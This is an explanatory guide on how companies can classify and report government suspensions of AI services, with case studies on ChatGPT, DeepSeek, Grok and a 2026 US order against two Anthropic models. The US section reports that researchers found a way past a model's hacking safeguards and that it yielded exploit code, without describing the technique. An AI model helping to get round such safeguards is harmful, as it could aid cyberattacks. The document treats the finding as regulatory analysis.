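# Government suspensions of AI services: how to class them, respond to them and report them

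## What a national suspension is and what incident reports are for

National governments have several times cut off an AI service that the public was already using. Italy cut off OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data. Other authorities have since acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and xAI's chatbot Grok. In June 2026, a United States order over national security led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, sometimes within days. A company that receives a suspension order therefore has to decide quickly whether a reportable incident has occurred.

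Under the reporting laws, whether a company must file an incident report after a suspension depends mostly on what went wrong with the AI and whom it hurt. The suspension order alone doesn't answer that question, because governments suspend services for good reasons and bad ones. To answer it, the company has to separate several things that news coverage of a suspension tends to treat as one.

### What counts as a suspension

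A national suspension is a temporary measure by a national government that stops people from using a deployed AI service, in one country or everywhere. A service is deployed if people outside the company already use it, so an order that holds back a launch is not a national suspension. The authority may be a ministry or an independent regulator; in Italy it was the data protection authority. A suspension may last until a fixed date or until the company meets some condition.

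An order can also cut off people it doesn't name. The US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

Several other measures look similar to a national suspension. For example, a government may forbid its own staff to use a service. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reported that Sweden banned government employees from using the browser versions of the two chatbots because of worries about data processing. The ban took effect on 26 October 2026. This is an employer's decision about its own tools and doesn't affect the public's access.

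A permanent ban has no end date, and it often applies to a kind of use, regardless of the company. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, added bans of this sort in 2026. They took effect on 2 December, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *EU AI Act implementation*, from the research project ALFIE, gives non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material as examples of what the amendment restricts.

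*How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) describes how Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the court agreed, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there, which could feel much like a suspension to the users affected. But the order would come from a state court, not a national government, and so far the attorney general has only requested it.

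A company may also withdraw a service on its own initiative, perhaps because it has found a fault. That is not a government measure, although the fault may still be reportable. The two are harder to tell apart when a company shuts a service down under pressure, or more widely than an order requires. A workable test is whether the service would have stayed up if the government had done nothing. By that test, the June 2026 shutdown was a suspension for Anthropic's American customers too, even though the directive did not name them.

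The AI Act's terms "recall" and "withdrawal" are easy to confuse with a suspension. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is a measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Either can be a company's decision or a government's, and neither implies that the service will come back.

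The last kind is the ordinary outage, in which servers fail without anyone deciding to stop the service. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains one of the EU's reporting duties, lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, alongside misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy. It also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which fits a crash well but a deliberate, ordered shutdown rather poorly.

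### Models, systems, services and the people around them

A suspension order usually names a product, but the problem may lie in a part of it that the order doesn't mention. The usual vocabulary has three levels, and official documents have used it inconsistently. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced most regulatory definitions to a handful of sources, chiefly reports by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The wording of those reports grew vaguer with each revision.

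They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses those numbers. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot belong to the system, and so does any database that the chatbot consults. Filters that screen questions or answers are harder to classify, because some of them contain trained parameters of their own. The AI Act draws a similar line. Recital 97, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs before it becomes a system. A service is a system that a company keeps running for other people to use through a website, an app or a programming interface.

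These levels matter because a suspension can apply to one level when the fault is at another. Sun and colleagues use the Italian case as an example. The authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training, but it restricted the service, which resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. The data may well have stayed embedded in the model throughout. By contrast, in a criminal case over AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material, a Chinese court placed the fault with the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because it found that the components they had added elicited the behaviour.

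The EU also divides reporting duties this way. The Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems, whose providers report to national authorities. Providers of systemic-risk models (general-purpose models whose capabilities and reach bring extra duties under the AI Act) report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

The European Commission's page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The term in American laws is "developer". A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot for its doctors is a deployer. Someone who asks the same chatbot for a recipe at home is neither, and "user" is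 the natural word for them.

People also often overlook the "downstream provider", such as a start-up that builds a legal-advice tool on another company's model. The start-up has duties for its own system. If a government suspends the underlying model, the start-up's product stops too, though the start-up has done nothing wrong and may have received no notice.

### What incident reports are for

The Commission's draft guidance gives several reasons for making providers report serious incidents. Reports give authorities early warning, so they can notice a harmful pattern before it spreads. They also hold providers accountable, let authorities order corrections in time, and let outsiders see something of how high-risk systems work, which the Commission hopes will build public trust. Learning is another purpose of reporting, although the draft does not list it separately. A developer that learns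 how a competitor's safeguard failed can check its own, provided somebody passes the information on.

A suspension changes how much each aim matters. The government that issued the order hardly needs an early warning about a problem it has just acted on, but authorities in other countries may need one badly. Even the suspending government may know only the symptom, such as a set of alarming outputs, and not the cause, the number of people affected or whether the fix works. A report can supply all of that. But reports take time to write and read. The draft guidance explains that the duty covers only serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive a stream of information that calls for no action.

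There are three reporting arrangements, and not all are compulsory. The AI Act and the American state laws impose legal duties, with a named recipient, a deadline and penalties. Even for these duties, start dates need checking. When the European Commission published its draft, its notice in *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start for the high-risk reporting rules. The 2026 amendment moved the deadlines, and the European Parliament's timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on the first large group of high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

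The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to tracking and documenting serious incidents involving their systemic-risk models, and to reporting them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. A provider that does not sign must still report under the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing does not prove compliance either. The Code states that it is not conclusive evidence, and the European Parliament's timeline notes that only formal harmonised standards, which do not yet exist for general-purpose models, give a company a legal presumption of conformity.

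Public databases of AI incidents have no legal force, so whether a case appears in one doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The best known official one is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers its cases from news reports. The OECD also covers more events than the AI Act does. It calls an event an "incident" if the development or use of an AI system led to actual harm, and a "hazard" if harm was only possible. A suspension may therefore lead to an entry in a public database within hours, even though the provider correctly files no report with any authority.

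### The event, the harm, the measure and the loss of service

The Commission's draft guidance notes in a footnote that EU laws seem to use "event" for the occurrence itself and "incident" for its concrete result. For a suspension, this distinction needs to go two steps further, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Marlow that answers health questions. After an update, Marlow starts quoting adult doses for children's medicines. One child goes to hospital and recovers. The health ministry orders the company to switch Marlow off nationwide, and it stays off for three weeks. In the second week, a patient at a rural clinic that had relied on Marlow to translate misunderstands his instructions, takes two drugs that he should never combine, and falls seriously ill.

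The wrong doses are the underlying event, meaning the government's stated reason for the suspension. The child's hospital stay is the harm that event caused. The ministry's order is the measure. The man's illness is a further harm, caused by losing the service, not by anything Marlow told him.

Each of these can be classed separately, and the classifications may differ. The child's case would raise a reporting question even if the ministry had never acted. If a researcher had spotted the wrong doses before any parent followed them, the ministry could have issued the same order, but the event would be at most a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the screenshots the ministry relied on were fake, there would still be a measure, and perhaps a sick man at the clinic, but no underlying event.

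The man's illness is the hardest of the four to classify. It is as serious as the child's, and it probably would not have happened without the suspension. But Marlow was unavailable at the clinic because of a government's instructions, not a malfunction, and one could fairly blame the clinic for having no other translator. The company may never hear of the illness, because providers, unlike deployers, generally do not see the effects of a lost service.

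The four parts also start at different times. The wrong doses began with the update, perhaps weeks before the order. Under the EU rules in the draft guidance, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, so its start date depends on whether the company already knew about the child or learned of the case from the ministry's letter.

Real cases can be divided in the same way. In a June 2026 statement, Anthropic said no one had disclosed to it a potential bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that had led to a harmful result, and apologised to customers for the disruption. By the company's account, the case involved a disputed event, no known harm from it, an unusually far-reaching measure, and a loss of service for a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

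### What a safety framework is

A suspended company has to consult its safety framework as well as incident laws. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. It typically sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what results would require stronger safeguards, and who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023, when no law required it.

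Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers of frontier models to write, follow and publish a framework. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to creating a framework, putting it into effect, keeping it up to date and notifying the AI Office of it. They must set criteria for what level of systemic risk is acceptable, judge each model against them, and use the result to decide whether to continue developing, offering or using the model. They also give the AI Office a report on each model before it reaches the market and keep that report current.

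A framework therefore covers some cases that incident laws don't. Incident laws mostly apply to events that have already happened, while a framework concerns what a model could do and how well its safeguards work. If someone convincingly demonstrates that users can get around those safeguards, this might not meet any legal definition of an incident, since nobody has been harmed, but the developer's own rules could still require it to test the model again. Frameworks deal only with severe risks. These include a weakness in safeguards against hacking, which the American government alleged in June 2026, but mostly exclude disputes over the legal basis for using personal data, like Italy's in 2023, however long the suspension lasts.

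## Identifying the order: suspensions over personal data and harmful content

A company can't class the event behind a suspension until it knows what the government has ordered. It should establish who issued the order, under what power, what the order covers, how the authority will enforce it, and what would end it.

The issuing authority and its conditions for restoring the service narrow down what could have gone wrong. A data protection authority can act only on the handling of personal data, so its complaint will concern data even if it also objects to the chatbot's answers. A communications ministry usually has power over illegal content, so it will look at the chatbot's outputs. The conditions are often the most useful part of the order, because a list of required fixes shows what the authority thinks is wrong.

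### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of subscribers' payment cards. Press reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

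Ten days after the bug, the authority's president signed an order alone. The authority's internal rules allow this in an emergency, but the full panel had to ratify the order at its next meeting, within thirty days, or it would lapse. The panel ratified it on 8 April. In the order, the Garante (2023) relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. That article lets an authority limit or ban the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything a company does with it, including collecting, storing and using it.

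The Garante gave four reasons for the order. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages although its own terms excluded children under 13. The bug that set off the investigation was not among these reasons, so a company in OpenAI's position would have to class both the bug and the reasons for the order. The bug came up again later, when the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a data breach.

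The order covered the personal data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. It gave no instructions to internet providers. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) records that OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy. The company had little choice, because a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing their data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). Disobeying the order could have brought fines and, under Italian law, between three months and two years in prison.

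OpenAI offered to cooperate, met the Garante's panel by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the limit. The authority answered with nine measures, which it set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven had to be in place by 30 April, and the limit would be off from the day OpenAI complied with them. The company had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on people's data;
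- let people object to its use of data about them that it had obtained elsewhere;
- let people have false information about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, deleted;
- show users the notice before they registered or when they returned;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training;
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it relied on "legitimate interest" instead of consent;
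- ask users' ages and turn away those who said they were minors.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, and until 31 May to submit a plan for real age checks, which had to start by 30 September. In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante explained that it could accept these later deadlines because the urgency that justified the limit would be gone once the company had met the first group of measures.

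On 28 April OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had complied with all seven requirements, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported the service's return the same day, 29 days after the order. But OpenAI also told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false information, and that people could meanwhile write in or fill out a form. This may have satisfied the order, which accepted deletion where correction was impossible. Still, at least one of the faults behind the suspension remained when ChatGPT returned.

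The Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes analysis of international data rules, nevertheless counts the suspension as a practical success because within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age verification system. The Forum is right about the first two, but "age verification system" overstates what OpenAI introduced in April, which was a box in which users stated their own age. OpenAI did not tell the Garante until 29 September that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages.

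The investigation continued after the service returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 breach, identify a legal basis before it began training, publish an adequate privacy policy, verify ages, or carry out the campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled that decision. Under the GDPR, a company whose data processing affects several EU countries generally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU base. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, and found no legal basis for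 the Garante's argument that it could keep jurisdiction over breaches complete by that date.

The judgment does not clear OpenAI, because the judge did not examine whether it had broken the rules. OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign, not the 2023 suspension. The court pointed out that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures if it thinks people's rights need urgent protection, so a company with an Irish base can't assume that an urgent order from another EU country is void.

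### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante used the same article of the GDPR against DeepSeek, with a very different result. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and issued its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that day.

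The Garante found that the companies behind DeepSeek published their privacy policy only in English, gave no specific legal basis for each use of data, stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, had not appointed a representative in the EU, and did not properly answer its questions. All of these are failures to comply with data law. The Garante did not point to anyone DeepSeek had harmed.

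It's hard to say whether this was a suspension. The Garante acted urgently and before completing its investigation, which suggests a temporary measure. But it called the limit "definitive" and set no conditions for the service's return, though it reserved the right to decide otherwise after the investigation. In 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum still described the ban as continuing, so the emergency measure has in effect become indefinite.

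The case also shows why a company should check dates against more than one document. The Garante's order dates DeepSeek's reply to 29 January, but its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the 30th as the day the reply arrived. The order also cites a version of the privacy policy from December 2025, more than ten months after the order was issued, presumably a mistake for 2024.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a different approach. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The commission thought that fixing the problems would take a long time and, according to its press release, "recommended that DeepSeek temporarily suspend its service" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek accepted. The app left Korean app stores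 at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, and the commission announced this on Monday 17 February. According to the release, DeepSeek would resume service "once necessary improvements are made" (The Korea Times, 2025).

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, labels the suspension voluntary, which is formally correct. But officials said they knew of no other country where DeepSeek had withdrawn of its own accord, so the app would almost certainly have stayed available if the commission had done nothing.

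The measure was also much narrower than the word "suspension" suggests, because it stopped only new downloads. People who had already installed the app, or who used DeepSeek on a computer, could keep using the service, as officials explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, said the company had no suitable way to cut off existing users and blocking was difficult because of how the internet works. The commission only asked these users to be careful about what they typed.

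At the time of the suspension, the commission had confirmed that DeepSeek was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but had not confirmed what the information was. It published fuller findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent device, network and app data, along with what users typed, to four or five companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to a ByteDance affiliate, appoint a representative in Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the same standing as an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

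Nam said that a company that accepted and carried out the recommendations could decide for itself when to resume downloads. DeepSeek made its app available again four days later, on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025), so the suspension lasted 72 days. The commission did not close the case until 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert.

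*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators treated the company, contrasts the two countries and credits Korea's sustained engagement with producing compliance and a working service. The comparison is a little unfair to Italy. DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, but told the Korean commission that it had neglected Korean law and wanted to cooperate. An authority can't negotiate improvements with a company that denies being in the country. The Korean approach also had a drawback, since existing users kept sending data for ten weeks to a service that the commission considered unlawful in several respects.

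The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its year's work, describes two less famous Italian cases from 2025. One was the suspension of FaceBoarding, a facial recognition system for passengers at Milan's Linate airport. The authority suspended it because it kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 people in a central archive without giving them adequate control over it. A company that thinks only of chatbots could overlook this precedent, because people encountered the AI service at an airport gate.

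The other case was Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Garante provisionally limited its processing of personal data after many press reports about victims, most of them women and some minors. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a data authority can use its ordinary powers against sexual images. The Garante left general-purpose services such as Grok and ChatGPT available, but issued a warning about the law to people who use them to make fake images or audio of others.

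### Grok and sexualised images

In July 2025, a Turkish court had already ordered a block on some of the text produced by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X. The order came after Grok produced text insulting President Erdoğan and religious values. People in Turkey could still use the chatbot, so the order was closer to removing individual posts than to a suspension.

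In January 2026 three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok because people were using its image generator to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Indonesia's communications ministry acted first, blocking access on 10 January and summoning X to explain itself. Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesia officially blocks Grok as AI deepfake scrutiny intensifies across markets* (2026) gives the legal basis as Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020, which requires private companies that run online systems to ensure that those systems don't host, facilitate or distribute prohibited content.

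This regulation makes the operator responsible for its system regardless of who typed the request, so the ministry's complaint concerned Grok's safeguards. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, said preliminary findings showed inadequate controls against pornographic content based on real photographs of Indonesians, and that this "risks serious violations" of their privacy and image rights. He did not say how many such images existed or whom they showed.

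Malaysia's communications regulator followed with a block on Grok on 11 January, citing "repeated misuse" of it to produce obscene and non-consensual images, including some of women and minors. The regulator said it had sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. It called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings went on, and appointed solicitors. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

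The dates on which access returned are less certain because trade press reports conflict. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), dated 26 January, reports that all three countries restored access by that weekend. This can't be right for Indonesia, because the ministry's own statement described the return as still under way. Reuters saw that statement on 1 February, and The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported it the same day. ContentAsia is the better source for the Philippines because it quotes the government department on a block that ended on 21 January, while Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause* (2026) still described the country as considering whether to lift it. Malaysia's regulator met X on 21 January and restored access within days, after a block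 of nearly two weeks.

Indonesia attached the clearest conditions. X Corp, which runs the social network X, gave the ministry a written commitment to "layered" measures: stronger technical safeguards, limits on who could use certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents. Sabar called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry said it would keep verifying the measures and would block Grok again if it found violations. The commitment to incident response procedures is directly relevant to incident reporting, because a company that has told a government it has such procedures would struggle to justify having no record of what they found.

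Malaysia's regulator said that X had added preventive and security measures, but did not name them. The regulator also promised to deal firmly with any breach of Malaysian law. The Philippine authorities acknowledged X's explanation and corrective actions. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Renato Paraiso of the country's cybercrime centre. The check must have been brief, because the whole suspension lasted five days.

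### How governments enforced the suspensions

| Case | Dates and length | Legal basis | Stated reason | Means of enforcement | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 30 March to 28 April 2023 (29 days) | GDPR Article 58(2)(f), provisional limit | No notice to users, no legal basis for training, inaccurate data, no age checks | Limit on data processing; OpenAI blocked Italian users itself | Seven measures by 30 April; two more afterwards |
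| Italy, DeepSeek | From 30 January 2025; still in force in 2026 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f), "definitive" limit | Inadequate answers and privacy policy, data stored in China, no EU representative | Limit on data processing; the app had already left Italian stores | None set |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 February to 28 April 2025 (72 days) | Recommendation, to bring the app into line with the Personal Information Protection Act | Undisclosed data transfers, excessive collection | DeepSeek stopped new downloads | Improvements under the act; DeepSeek chose the date |
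| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January to about 1 February 2026 (three weeks) | Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020 | Inadequate controls against sexual deepfakes | Network block | Written commitment from X, with continued checks |
| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January to shortly after 21 January 2026 (nearly two weeks) | Interim measure by the communications regulator during legal proceedings | Repeated misuse for sexual images, including of minors | Network block | Confirmation of new safeguards |
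| Philippines, Grok | 16 to 21 January 2026 (5 days) | The department cited a presidential order on online safety | Sexual and manipulated images; other countries' actions | National block | Official check of X's corrective actions |

In a network block, the government tells internet providers to stop connecting people to the service, which they usually do by refusing to look up its address. This is quick and needs no cooperation from a foreign firm, but it doesn't stop everyone. Malaysia blocked Grok this way, and people could get round the block by changing a setting on their device or by using a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Grok was also harder to block because it is built into X. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an internet provider can't easily tell whether someone is reading posts or generating a picture. To remove Grok completely, a government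 would have to block the whole social network or get X to switch the chatbot off.

A measure addressed to the company can be more precise, because the company controls the accounts, the app store listings and the features. Korea's recommendation and the American order of June 2026 both worked this way. The company can cut off one country or one function and restore it within minutes. It can also choose a restriction that does it little harm, as DeepSeek did when it gave up new Korean users but kept its existing ones.

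A limit on data processing leaves the company to work out how to comply. OpenAI could in principle have looked for a way to run ChatGPT in Italy without personal data, but it took the obvious course and withdrew the service there. This kind of order depends heavily on the threat of penalties. OpenAI had good reason to stay on good terms with European regulators, whereas DeepSeek maintained that the law did not apply to it, and its website was still open to Italians on the day of the order.

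These differences affect what a developer can learn about its own case. After a data limit, the developer has an order that gives reasons and cites numbered articles, a date of receipt and a right of appeal. The Italian orders gave a foreign company sixty days to go to court. After a network block, the developer may have only a press statement and a sudden fall in traffic from one country, so it should ask the ministry which regulation was applied and which outputs were at issue. Some people may keep using the service through VPNs, so the company can't assume that the harmful outputs stopped on the day of the block.

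### What a suspension reveals about harm

None of these measures required the authority to prove that anyone had been harmed. The Garante had to find that OpenAI's processing broke the GDPR, and a missing privacy notice breaks it even if no one is harmed as a result. The Garante did not include the clearest injury to users in that case, the exposure of their conversation titles and card details, in its reasons for the suspension. A developer that looked only at the order would have missed the event that most resembled an incident.

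The evidence in the Korean case is firmer, because the commission inspected the service and traced actual transfers of what users had typed. It doesn't show what ByteDance's affiliate did with the data, or whether anyone was worse off.

In the Grok case, each government's wording matters. Indonesia, relying on preliminary findings, cited a risk and missing controls. Malaysia cited repeated misuse that had already produced images of women and minors. This is a much stronger claim, because making and spreading such an image can injure the person shown as soon as others see it. Whether the images amount to a serious incident under the EU's AI Act is a separate legal question. But although the two blocks looked the same to users, a developer that received both statements would have more reason to start looking for victims after the Malaysian one.

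The Philippine statement deserves more caution. The government's technical assessment found that Grok had "previously been associated with" sexual and manipulated images, which had "prompted regulatory actions" in Indonesia and Malaysia. The third block was therefore based partly on the first two. All three suspensions came within a week and may have rested largely on the same images and news reports, rather than on three separate findings of harm. A developer that judges how bad an event was by counting suspensions will overestimate it whenever governments copy one another.

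The end of a suspension also does not show that the original complaint was mistaken. Indonesia restored Grok on the basis of a promise, and the Garante fined OpenAI eighteen months after ChatGPT came back. DeepSeek returned to Korean app stores four days after the commission had published its most damaging findings.

The absence of a suspension is equally weak evidence that nothing happened. While the three blocks were in force or about to begin, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was investigating whether Grok had broken laws that protect people from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. The British government warned X of fines of up to 10% of its qualifying global revenue and of court orders that could restrict access. It left Grok running in the meantime, although women in Britain whose photographs Grok had altered suffered the same injury as women in Indonesia.

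## The United States order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night it had switched both off. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use its models for cyber defence.

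The order came about because researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June.

Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, gives the wording. The requirement covered every destination worldwide and every "foreign person" wherever located, which for individuals means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. This was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, but Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop serving those people at once.

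Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

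### How an order about foreigners stopped the service for everyone

Most services can block a country by refusing connections from its internet addresses, but that would have dealt with only part of this order. American export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle, whose internet address would not distinguish her from an American colleague.

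Anthropic said it suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many businesses had built the models into internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that sends requests automatically. A foreign employee of an American customer could use Fable 5 through such a tool without opening an Anthropic account, so checking individual log-ins would not have been enough.

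The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers whose software automatically switched to the newest model could still lose service without having chosen either suspended model. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when their access stopped and which substitute they used.

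### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the finding was minor. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few simple, previously known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. But it said that every model it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including its older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

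This is good evidence that the reported examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have made possible, which was presumably the government's worry. Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

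The government's reasons are less clear. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Later explanations came from several people and were partly about the company's behaviour. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. The Atlantic Council says a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed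 the company's "recklessness".

Neither of Anthropic's public accounts mentions a request to withdraw Fable 5 before the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted such requests. If that is right, his resistance helps explain why the government chose such a drastic measure. But only the weakness in the safeguard belongs in the underlying event, because a company's refusal to cooperate isn't a problem with its AI.

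The government gave its most formal explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group would use the bypass, but this claim comes from anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

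### Whether the motive was political

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, also saw politics in the decision and asked whether the government could now shut down an AI lab every time someone reported a weakness.

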